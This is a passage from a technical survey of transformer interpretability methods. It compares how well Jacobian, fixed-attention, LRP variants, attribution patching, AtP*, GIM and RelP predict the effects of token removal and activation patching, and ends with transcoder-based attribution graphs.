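$\bar J$ maps $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 3)$, so the layer removes the change from the first direction and writes three times as much in the second. Both eigenvalues of $\bar J$ are still $-1$, as they would be if the layer only cancelled the change. This analysis therefore doesn't distinguish a layer that moves information to a new direction from one that deletes it.

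This ambiguity affects the interpretation that Patrawala and colleagues favour, in which one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates at the final "202", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They say they did not test this hypothesis explicitly.

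The eigenvalues also describe only small changes. An eigenvalue of $-1$ means that the layer would cancel a small increase in a feature, but testing whether it cancelled the amount already present requires removing that amount. Removing the whole earlier contribution corresponds to $\alpha = -1$, well outside the range of the Jacobian test. The rescaling experiment does cover $\alpha = -1$, because it runs the actual layer. At that value, the later layer's contribution sometimes pointed in the same direction as the removed one, which is consistent with compensation.

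The correction began to weaken once $\alpha$ exceeded 2, meaning that the earlier contribution was more than three times its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues measured the opposition between the two layers at these scales but did not test the Jacobian's error there. Because of normalisation, the linear prediction must eventually fail. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalised input depends more and more on the direction of $a$ alone, so the layer's contribution approaches a fixed vector while the Jacobian's prediction grows without limit.

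## Input-removal tests of attribution scores

Input-removal tests judge attribution scores by deleting parts of the input. Deleting a word from a prompt is a far larger change than making one layer's contribution 10% stronger. The researcher scores every token of a text, or every patch of an image, then removes them one at a time in order of score and records the output after each removal. If the scores identify what the model relied on, the output should change quickly when the highest-scoring tokens go first and slowly when the lowest-scoring tokens go first. A common summary is the area between the output curves for these two orders. Some tests instead start from a blank text and add the highest-scoring tokens first.

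*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces these tests to work on image classifiers, where researchers altered pixels in order of relevance. With text, removing a token usually means replacing it with a placeholder or preventing the model from attending to it. In the leave-one-out test, researchers remove a token, record the change in the output, and restore the token before removing the next.

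### What the two maps predict about a removal

Removing token $i$ by setting its vector to zero changes the input by $-x_i$. The affine map built from the Jacobian then predicts that a logit $f$ falls by $x_i^\top\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, the token's gradient-times-input score. The map's offset cancels because it is the same before and after the removal. A fixed-attention map also predicts a fall equal to the token's attribution score. Leave-one-out tests therefore check how well each map predicts a large change, even if the scores were meant only to divide the output among the tokens.

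For a single head, we can work out the exact effect of masking a source position $j$. The other scores stay the same, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one. The output therefore falls by

$$o_i - o_i^{(-j)} = a_{ij}\,\big(v_j - \bar v_{-j}\big), \qquad v_j = W_{OV}\hat x_j,$$

where $\bar v_{-j}$ is the average of the other positions' vectors under the rescaled weights. The fixed-attention score is $a_{ij}v_j$, which leaves out what the other positions contribute when they take over the masked position's share. If every position offers the same nonzero vector, masking one of them changes nothing, yet each has a nonzero score.

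### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Many removal tests use scores from LRP, which treats the output logit as the total relevance and passes it backward one operation at a time. In a linear layer $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{y_j}\,\mathcal{R}(y_j).$$

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has relevance 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) In a chain of linear layers, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Nonlinear operations need their own rules, and the two main versions of LRP for transformers differ in their rule for attention.

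Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), the detaching method of Ali and colleagues, holds attention weights and normalisation denominators constant, so queries and keys receive no relevance.

The alternative comes from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*. Their method splits the relevance of each product $a_{ij}v_j$ equally between the attention weight and the value. It then passes the weights' half back to the scores by a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax,

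$$\mathcal{R}(s_j) = s_j\Big(\mathcal{R}(a_j) - a_j\sum_m \mathcal{R}(a_m)\Big),$$

and splits each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. The Taylor expansion has an offset, which absorbs some of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because a softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes AttnLRP as the input times a gradient with modified local Jacobians. AttnLRP uses the true derivative of the softmax, but it halves the relevance at every product, treats normalisation denominators as constants, and passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. Any difference in performance between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is therefore evidence about the query-key path in this modified form, not under the plain Jacobian.

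The two-token head from the theoretical analysis, with inputs 1 and 2 and an output of 1.8808, gives different scores under each method:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (fixed attention) | 0.1192 | 1.7616 | 1.8808 |
| AttnLRP | 0.0071 | 1.0383 | 1.0454 |
| Gradient times input | −0.0908 | 2.3916 | 2.3008 |
| Actual fall when masked | −0.1192 | 0.8808 | 0.7616 |

The AttnLRP scores add up to less than the output because the softmax offset absorbs 0.8354. Masking position 1 raises the output, and only gradient times input gives that position the correct sign. But all three methods rank position 2 above position 1, so a test that uses only the order of the scores could not distinguish the methods.

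### Results from 2022 and 2024

Ali and colleagues tested their method on nine datasets, including film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. They started from a blank input, added the highest-scoring parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area is better. The last column below is the unweighted average of their nine results.

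| Scores | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Tweets (emotion) | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.535 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.737 |
| LayerNorm denominators constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.777 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.783 |

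Holding both the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators constant raised the mean by 0.055. Holding only the denominators constant raised it by 0.049, while holding only the attention weights constant raised it by 0.009 and made the IMDB result slightly worse. These results mainly support treating the denominators as constants and provide little evidence about the query-key path. Holding the denominators constant probably helps because LayerNorm's derivative otherwise passes back almost no relevance, even when removing a vector would greatly change the output.

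Constant attention weights made more difference when Ali and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens first and measured the squared change in the logits, where lower is better. On SST-2, gradient times input scored 2.10. Holding the denominators constant reduced this to 1.78, and holding the attention weights constant as well reduced it to 1.56. But on one of the dialogue datasets, holding only the attention weights constant worsened the score from 1.57 to 1.69.

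Two years later, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on larger models, using the area between the two removal curves (higher is better).

| Model and data | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |

The vision transformer in the last row shows the widest relative gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but most of that gap comes from a noise-reducing rule, called the γ-rule, which AttnLRP used in the linear layers and CP-LRP did not. When Achtibat and colleagues gave CP-LRP the same rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, leaving a gap of only 0.13 to be explained by the treatment of attention and any other differences.

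The Llama results don't have this problem, but they may not isolate the effect of the softmax either. Achtibat and colleagues also tested question answering, checking whether the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer. AttnLRP succeeded in 96% of cases on Mixtral 8x7B and CP-LRP in 50%, whereas on Flan-T5-XL the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its gated MLPs and to the extra softmax that chooses which MLPs process each token. Llama 2 also has gated MLPs, so they may cause some of its gap.

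Arras and colleagues note that the earlier work had never compared LRP with ALTI-Logit, another method that holds attention weights and normalisation denominators constant. ALTI-Logit divides a logit among input tokens and MLP outputs, without tracing the MLP outputs further back. ALTI-Logit, CP-LRP and AttnLRP had each performed best in the evaluations that accompanied them.

### Comparing the scores with leave-one-out effects

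In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the comparison most directly relevant to prediction. They fine-tuned BERT on two film-review datasets, masked each token in turn, and correlated the change in the logit with the token's score. They also measured the gap between the two removal curves.

| Scores | SST: correlation | SST: curve gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: curve gap |
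|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the values.)

CP-LRP, which holds attention weights constant, predicted the effect of masking one token clearly better than AttnLRP on SST, while AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the removal curves. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations were almost equal, and CP-LRP was ahead on the curves. You et al. describe CP-LRP as generally behind AttnLRP on removal-curve measures, but their IMDB result contradicts this. Neither method predicts single removals well on the longer IMDB reviews, since a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7% of the variance.

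They then replaced the AttnLRP rule with the CP-LRP rule in only some layers. The correlation improved most in the middle and later layers. When they changed a single layer, the improvement peaked around layers 6 and 10 of 12. They attribute this to flat attention in several of these layers. If the attention scores are large but similar, the weights look uniform, and the local derivative is a poor guide to what would happen if an influential token were removed. This failure to predict a switch in attention is expected from theory.

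The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the softmax. Changing from AttnLRP to CP-LRP removes the softmax rule and also stops the method from giving half of each product's relevance to the attention weight. You et al. show separately that equal splitting is flawed because its result depends on how the product is grouped. For the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, although the function is the same.

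Attention without a softmax has this ambiguity, because a network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. You et al. built both versions with identical weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other and barely correlated with the leave-one-out effects (0.07 and −0.07). A softmax prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a weakness in the rule but doesn't measure how much it matters in ordinary transformers.

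These comparisons by You and colleagues did not include gradient times input, so they don't show how well the full Jacobian predicts the effect of a single removal. They did include integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its correlation with the leave-one-out effects was close to zero on both review datasets.

### The TensorLens deletion tests

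Atad and colleagues tested their fixed-attention map by masking up to 30% of the input in order of score. They measured the squared change in the model's final hidden vector and took the area under the resulting curve, so a larger area means the masked parts mattered more to that vector. The map gives a matrix $L_j$ for each input position, and they scored each position by either the norm of $L_j$ or the inner product of the position's contribution $L_j x_j$ with the final vector.

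On DeiT-Base, an image classifier, the inner product scored over 0.82 and the norm 0.66. Eight baselines that combine attention matrices across heads and layers all scored below 0.6. On BERT with IMDB reviews, the inner product scored over 0.158, the norm 0.101, and the baselines below 0.09. In both cases, the inner product outscored the norm by more than the norm outscored the best baseline. Much of the success therefore depends on how one turns the matrix into scores, particularly on using the actual input and output vectors.

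The advantage disappeared on decoder models, which predict the next token. On Pythia-1B, the best version of the map and the best baseline both scored 3.708. That baseline averaged attention weights over heads and layers, after adjusting them for the size of the vectors moved, the residual connection and LayerNorm. On Phi-1.5, two of the averaging baselines beat Atad and colleagues' method on this measure, with 0.934 and 0.905 against 0.892, although they write that it came first or second on every benchmark.

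They suggest that next-token prediction depends mostly on nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative. Their result for Gemma 3 270M fits this. The model is also a decoder, but they used a version trained to classify the sentiment of reviews, and the map scored 0.049 and the best baseline 0.024.

These tests support the fixed-attention map over methods that ignore most of the model's parameters. They don't show whether it is better than the Jacobian or AttnLRP, because Atad and colleagues included neither as a baseline. A large change in the hidden vector also doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

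### Tests that leave the input intact

An alternative to removal is to choose a task where we know which part of the input should matter. Arras and colleagues use subject-verb agreement. They attribute the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms to the input tokens, then measure how much of the positive relevance falls on the verb's subject. This avoids unnatural inputs, but it assumes the model relies on the subject. In "these keys are", a model could get the plural from "these", and a correct explanation would then get a lower score.

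Localisation tests on images make the same kind of assumption when they check whether high scores fall on the object the model has to recognise. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares two treatments of attention in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Holding the attention weights constant gave a localisation score of 0.711, while a full gradient through the attention block gave 0.624. The comparison uses the configuration the researchers chose for its localisation, so the margin may be smaller in other configurations.

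*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust both localisation and removal tests on recent vision models. The researchers extend LRP to vision transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to windows, and use the CP-LRP rule for attention throughout. Across 14 attribution methods and 10 architectures, they found that the standard masking-based measure was indistinguishable from noise. These models are robust enough that masking an important region often leaves the prediction unchanged.

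They found the opposite problem with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. On datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the image gets a near-perfect score without using the image. The test also misses serious errors. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five of these architectures without adding rules for the new operations, the total relevance either fell to zero inside the network or grew several times too large, yet the maps still localised the object well.

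They therefore prefer to check whether relevance is conserved and whether scores agree with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a part of the image over many combinations of the other parts. Checking conservation helps find coding errors and missing rules, but it is a poor way to compare methods. HiLRP conserves relevance by design, and so would a method that assigned the entire output to the first patch.

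### Why the rankings differ

Success on a conservation test doesn't imply success on a removal test, or vice versa, because conservation depends only on the sum of the scores and a removal curve depends only on their order. If the sum is positive but wrong, multiplying every score by the same positive number can correct it without changing any removal curve.

Matching the effect of removing each input can conflict with conservation, which requires the scores to sum to the output. In the product $2 \times 3 \times 4$, setting any one factor to zero reduces the output by 24, so the three removal effects add up to 72, and scores that sum to the output of 24 cannot match them all. Gradient times input gives each factor a score of 24, which correctly predicts every single removal but violates conservation. Attention multiplies weights by values and queries by keys, so the same conflict can arise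 there, although the softmax makes the sizes of the effects harder to work out.

Removing tokens cumulatively also differs from removing each one alone. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for a positive classification. Masking one changes little, so both have small leave-one-out effects, but masking both could reverse the prediction. Such redundancy may explain why, on IMDB, ranking tokens by their measured leave-one-out effects produced a curve gap of only 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. You et al. suggest that tokens in longer reviews are more strongly correlated, which would produce this result.

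Researchers usually compute the scores only once, on the reference input, but a removal curve tests them on inputs that differ from it more and more. After the first few removals, the attention weights, denominators and gates have all changed, so the scores describe a different input from the one being tested. The text may also have become unlike anything in the training data, in which case the output can change because the input is strange rather than because the model has lost evidence. Achtibat and colleagues and You and colleagues both acknowledge this risk. The choice of replacement also matters, because a placeholder, unlike a masked token, still receives some attention.

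## Activation patching compared with linear predictions

Deleting tokens often produces strange text. Activation patching avoids this by replacing an internal activation with the value the model computed for another ordinary prompt. The replacement is a known vector, so a linear map gives a specific prediction of its effect, and running the patched model shows how accurate that prediction is.

### Attribution patching

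Let $c$ be one component's activation in the reference run and $c'$ its activation on the other prompt. Let $f(c)$ be a metric, such as the difference between two logits, as a function of that activation alone, with the later layers recomputed. The true effect of the patch and its first-order estimate are

$$\Delta = f(c') - f(c), \qquad \hat\Delta = (c' - c)^\top\, \nabla f(c).$$

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed this estimate as a fast substitute for activation patching. It uses the Jacobian to predict how the deviation $c'-c$ changes the metric. It therefore includes first-order effects through both the value path and the query-key path, and the offset cancels.

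Activation patching needs a new forward pass for every component. Attribution patching needs two forward passes to record the activations on both prompts and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every component at once. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, which is 30,000 times less compute.

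Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". The usual metric is the difference between the two names' logits.

### Where the estimate held in GPT-2 Small

Nanda compared estimates with true effects on this task in GPT-2 Small. The approximation was good for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most whole layers. It was bad for the full residual stream and for the output of the first MLP. Nanda suspects that the first MLP acts as an extension of the token embedding, which has only one value for each token, and that a linear approximation therefore works poorly there.

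LayerNorm explains much of the failure in the residual stream. Its derivative discards any change along the current vector, and replacing the whole vector makes a large change in that direction. Suppose the final normalisation rescales every vector to length 1, the metric is the second entry of the result minus the first, and a patch replaces $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$. The metric rises from −1 to 1, but the derivative predicts a rise of only 1. Holding the denominator constant gives the correct rise of 2, and is exact for this step whenever the old and new vectors have the same length. Nanda had expected the linear prediction to work almost perfectly for patches near the last layer, since little computation remains after them, and suggested holding the LayerNorm denominators constant to fix the problem.

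### False negatives and AtP\*

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it as a filter, estimating every component's effect with little compute and then running activation patching on the highest-scoring components. Overestimating a component's effect wastes one forward pass, but underestimating an important component's effect means missing that component. They found two causes of these false negatives, and their method AtP\* corrects for both.

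One cause is saturated attention, where theory predicts that the softmax derivative is too small. Suppose the two positions in the earlier head, with weights of 0.01 and 0.99, would contribute 4 and 1 to the metric at full weight. If patching the first position's key swaps the weights, the head's contribution rises from 1.03 to 3.97, an increase of 2.94. Attribution patching predicts an increase of 0.27.

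AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for the new query or key and uses the gradient only from that point on. For a patched query at position $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{query}} = \sum_j \big(a_{ij}^{\text{new}} - a_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}}.$$

In the example, the weights change by +0.98 and −0.98, which gives the full 2.94. For a patched key, the same calculation covers every query that can attend to it. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

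This fix keeps the query-key path and corrects its first step, but only for queries and keys that the researcher patches directly. If the researcher patches the output of an earlier head, any effect on later attention is still estimated with the ordinary softmax derivative.

The other cause is cancellation between routes. For example, a neuron might raise the metric by 5 directly and lower it by 4.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by only 2%, the estimate becomes 0.002, fifty times too small. AtP\* counters this with GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer to zero, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute estimates. In a 36-layer model, with the indirect effect passing through a single layer, the averaged score for this neuron would be about 0.14. The score would be almost the same if the two routes cancelled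 exactly, so GradDrop can also give a sizeable score to a component with no net effect.

Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they built by patching groups of components, and AtP\* usually further reduced the number needed to find the hardest cases. On a pair of prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement among attention components in Pythia 12B. GradDrop recovered some neurons with large effects, but it requires an extra backward pass per layer, and its benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompt pairs.

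The evidence that cancellation caused these neuron errors is mixed. For the three worst cases that GradDrop corrected, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit this explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect routes.

These results concern how AtP\* ranks components. Kramár and colleagues present no evidence on how closely the sizes of the estimated effects match those of the true effects, so AtP\* could find the right components while predicting their effects poorly.

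### Self-repair and GIM

A component can be important even if patching it has a small effect, because the rest of the network may compensate for the change, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, "backup" heads take over when researchers ablate a head that normally copies the answer. LayerNorm can also compensate for a removed contribution by scaling up what remains.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose the head's scores for three positions are 5, 5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.997. Masking either of the first two positions lowers the output by only 0.003, because the other takes over its weight, but masking both lowers it to zero. The derivative with respect to either of the first two scores is only 0.0017, because the covariance between scores and values is nearly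 zero when the attended values are alike.

The gradient is right here that changing one score has an effect close to zero. Edin and colleagues want a larger attribution because the two positions jointly determine the output. They compare the positions to two soldiers in a firing squad, who are both responsible even though either shot would have been enough. GIM therefore has a different target from AtP\*, which tries to estimate the effect of a single patch.

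GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but computes the softmax derivative at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and spreads the weights more evenly. In the example, this raises the derivative to 0.0095. This method keeps the query-key path, but its softmax derivative differs from the real one. GIM also treats LayerNorm denominators as constants and halves the gradient at three products: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

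Halving sometimes moves GIM's estimate further from the effect of a single patch. If a patched value vector affects the metric only through linear steps, attribution patching predicts the effect exactly, while GIM predicts half of it.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM by removing tokens cumulatively, which suits their aim better than single patches do. The table shows their results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as the average fall in the output relative to its original value, where higher is better.

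| Scores | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CP-LRP (attention weights constant) | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

GIM and AttnLRP have similar scores even though AttnLRP uses the ordinary softmax derivative, so most of GIM's advantage over gradient times input probably comes from the features they share, constant denominators and halved products. Ablations by Edin and colleagues support this, since those two changes together produced a substantial gain. The higher temperature added to the gain for most models but sometimes made results worse for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They could not explain this exception, and acknowledge that they have not shown that correcting self-repair causes the gain.

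CP-LRP has no rule for gated MLPs, which all these models contain, so its poor results are also not clear evidence that the query-key path matters.

Edin and colleagues also scored internal activations in Llama 3.2 1B, replacing them cumulatively with layer averages. GIM outperformed attribution patching and the softmax correction from AtP\* in the early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better than GIM in the middle and late layers. They write that AtP\* ignores the softmax's normalisation, but the published AtP\* formula includes the normalisation because it recomputes the whole row of attention weights.

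### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared its estimates directly with the effects of single patches. RelP multiplies the same activation difference by an LRP coefficient instead of the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this coefficient as the gradient of a replacement model with the same forward pass but a modified backward pass.

The comparison used 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models. The table shows the correlation of attribution patching (AtP) and RelP with true patching effects in four of the models, and the unweighted mean over all eight.

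| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Mean of eight | 0.482 | 0.926 | 0.816 | 0.911 | 0.612 | 0.840 |

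RelP improved every correlation except the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Nanda had also found attribution patching unreliable for the residual stream, but for MLP outputs only in the first layer. For attention outputs, most of the average gain came from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2 7B. In the other six models, the change was between −0.017 and +0.032. Even with RelP, all three correlations for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, were below 0.63.

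These gains might look like evidence for holding attention weights constant, because the main text of *RelP* includes that rule in its list of propagation rules for transformers. The appendix, however, states that the experiments did not use it for any model. The rules that they did use were:

| Operation | Backward pass in the RelP experiments |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | denominator constant |
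| GELU and SiLU | $\Phi(x)$ or $\sigma(x)$ constant, $x$ live |
| Gated MLP product (Qwen2 and Gemma 2 only) | gradient through each branch halved |
| Linear layers | ordinary gradient |
| Attention | ordinary gradient, including softmax, queries and keys |

($\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative function, which plays the same role in GELU as the sigmoid does in SiLU.)

RelP therefore keeps the query-key path with its ordinary derivative, and its gains come from how it handles other nonlinearities. The gains for the residual stream fit Nanda's explanation that LayerNorm causes much of the error there, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the normalisation and activation rules separately. They also did not test a version with constant attention weights, which would have shown whether dropping the query-key path helps or hurts.

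A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate effect sizes, since doubling every estimate leaves it unchanged. With the halving rule, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the size of the patch. For example, a gated unit might multiply 3 by 2, with both factors computed from the patched activation. If a patch reduces both factors by 10%, the output falls by 1.14. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 1.2, and the halved gradient predicts 0.6. If a patch reduces both factors to zero, the output falls by 6. The ordinary gradient then predicts 12, and the halved gradient predicts 6. The modified backward pass can therefore be more accurate for large patches, even though its slope is wrong.

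### Estimating the error itself

Another approach keeps the true gradient and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = c' - c,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. One additional backward pass gives the quadratic term without constructing $H$. Dividing the size of this term by $|\hat\Delta|$ gives a reliability score. If the score is near 1 or above, the omitted curvature may be as large as the estimate.

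In the saturated-attention example, the quadratic term is 1.23, so the score is about 4.5, which correctly indicates that the estimate of 0.27 is unreliable. Adding the term raises the estimate to 1.50, about half the true effect. If the starting weight were 0.0001 and the patch again swapped the weights, the score would be even higher, but the corrected estimate would be only 0.06 for a true effect of 3. Curvature at the reference input can thus show that an estimate is unreliable without providing an accurate correction. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide large patches into several steps and recompute both terms at each step, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

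They conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch, and criticise AtP\* and GIM for correcting only local curvature. Their main evidence is that the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the metric. This is a good argument against correcting MLP neurons locally, but it doesn't show that recomputing the softmax is ineffective when the patch changes a query or key. The criticism also applies poorly to GIM, since GIM changes the derivative of every softmax and normalisation downstream of the patch.

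The errors are also systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign. In Gemma 2 9B, patching a small sample of components and shifting the remaining estimates by the sample's median error gave a mean error 17% to 26% lower than using the same compute to patch the components with the largest estimates. For average effects on a factual-completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. Much of the error in a linear estimate can therefore remain after averaging over prompts.

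### One pair of prompts and one metric

A close match between $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ shows only that the linear map is accurate for the difference between two particular activations. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, the estimate and the true effect are both zero, however important the component is. In the IOI task, for example, whatever makes the model predict a name as the next word works equally well on both prompts, so patching doesn't reveal it.

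Reversing the patch can change the result. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the correct answer. Copying one head's activation from the correct run into the contrasting run restores the answer, but copying in the opposite direction changes nothing because the other head still produces it. The linear prediction also takes its gradient at a different reference input in each direction, so accuracy in one direction doesn't imply accuracy in the other. Kramár and colleagues found attribution patching only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so its usefulness for ranking doesn't depend entirely on carefully matched prompts.

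The metric limits what the test can show, because it reduces the whole output to one number. A map could predict the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" correctly and still be wrong about every other token. The choice of metric can also favour a linear method. Kramár and colleagues measured log-probability, but note that a logit difference might suit attribution patching better because it is linear in the final logits.

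How much the query-key path matters also depends on the intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping a whole activation between prompts kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were held fixed. Swapping only the component along a learned direction had effects outside the intended route, and these ran largely through the attention weights. According to the paper, a learned direction can raise an attention score enough to make a small attention weight large, whereas swapping the whole activation does not.

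## Circuit case studies with attention held fixed

Circuit studies aim to describe a model's computation on one prompt as a graph. The nodes stand for recognisable concepts, and the edges show how strongly each node affects the next. One widely used method holds attention weights fixed so that these effects are linear. Its case studies include prompts where the graph is useful and others where fixing the attention weights hides the main step.

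### Transcoders

MLP neurons make awkward nodes because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active on any token. For an input $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_s f_s\,\mathrm{dec}_s + b, \qquad f_s = \phi(\mathrm{enc}_s^\top x).$$

The encoder vector $\mathrm{enc}_s$ determines what activates feature $s$, and the decoder vector $\mathrm{dec}_s$ is what the feature writes to the residual stream. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP's output and penalises having many active features. Researchers then label each feature, usually by reading texts that activate it strongly, so a label such as "Sally" is a person's interpretation of the feature.

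In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute, which they estimate at about 210 GPU-hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B.

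These errors accumulate when transcoders replace every MLP at once. With attention computed as usual, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

### The local replacement model

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction and add back the reconstruction error as a constant vector. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values recorded on the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same construction with single-layer transcoders, and notes that the match holds only for the given input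 because the error terms are specific to it.

The match is exact by construction, as it is for Golden's map, so it doesn't measure the transcoder's quality. Even if every feature's output were zero, the error terms would contain the MLPs' entire output and the match would still be exact.

The attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge measures one node's direct effect on another. For two features at the same position, with no attention head in between, *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives it as the source feature's activation times the dot product $\mathrm{dec}_s \cdot \mathrm{enc}_t$. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Including attention, and writing the formula for single-layer transcoders, the edge is

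$$E_{s \to t} = f_s\;\mathrm{enc}_t^\top K\,\mathrm{dec}_s,$$

where $K$ is the fixed-attention matrix from the source's layer and position to the target's, with the MLPs left out. It sums over every path through heads and residual connections, as in the earlier path expansion.

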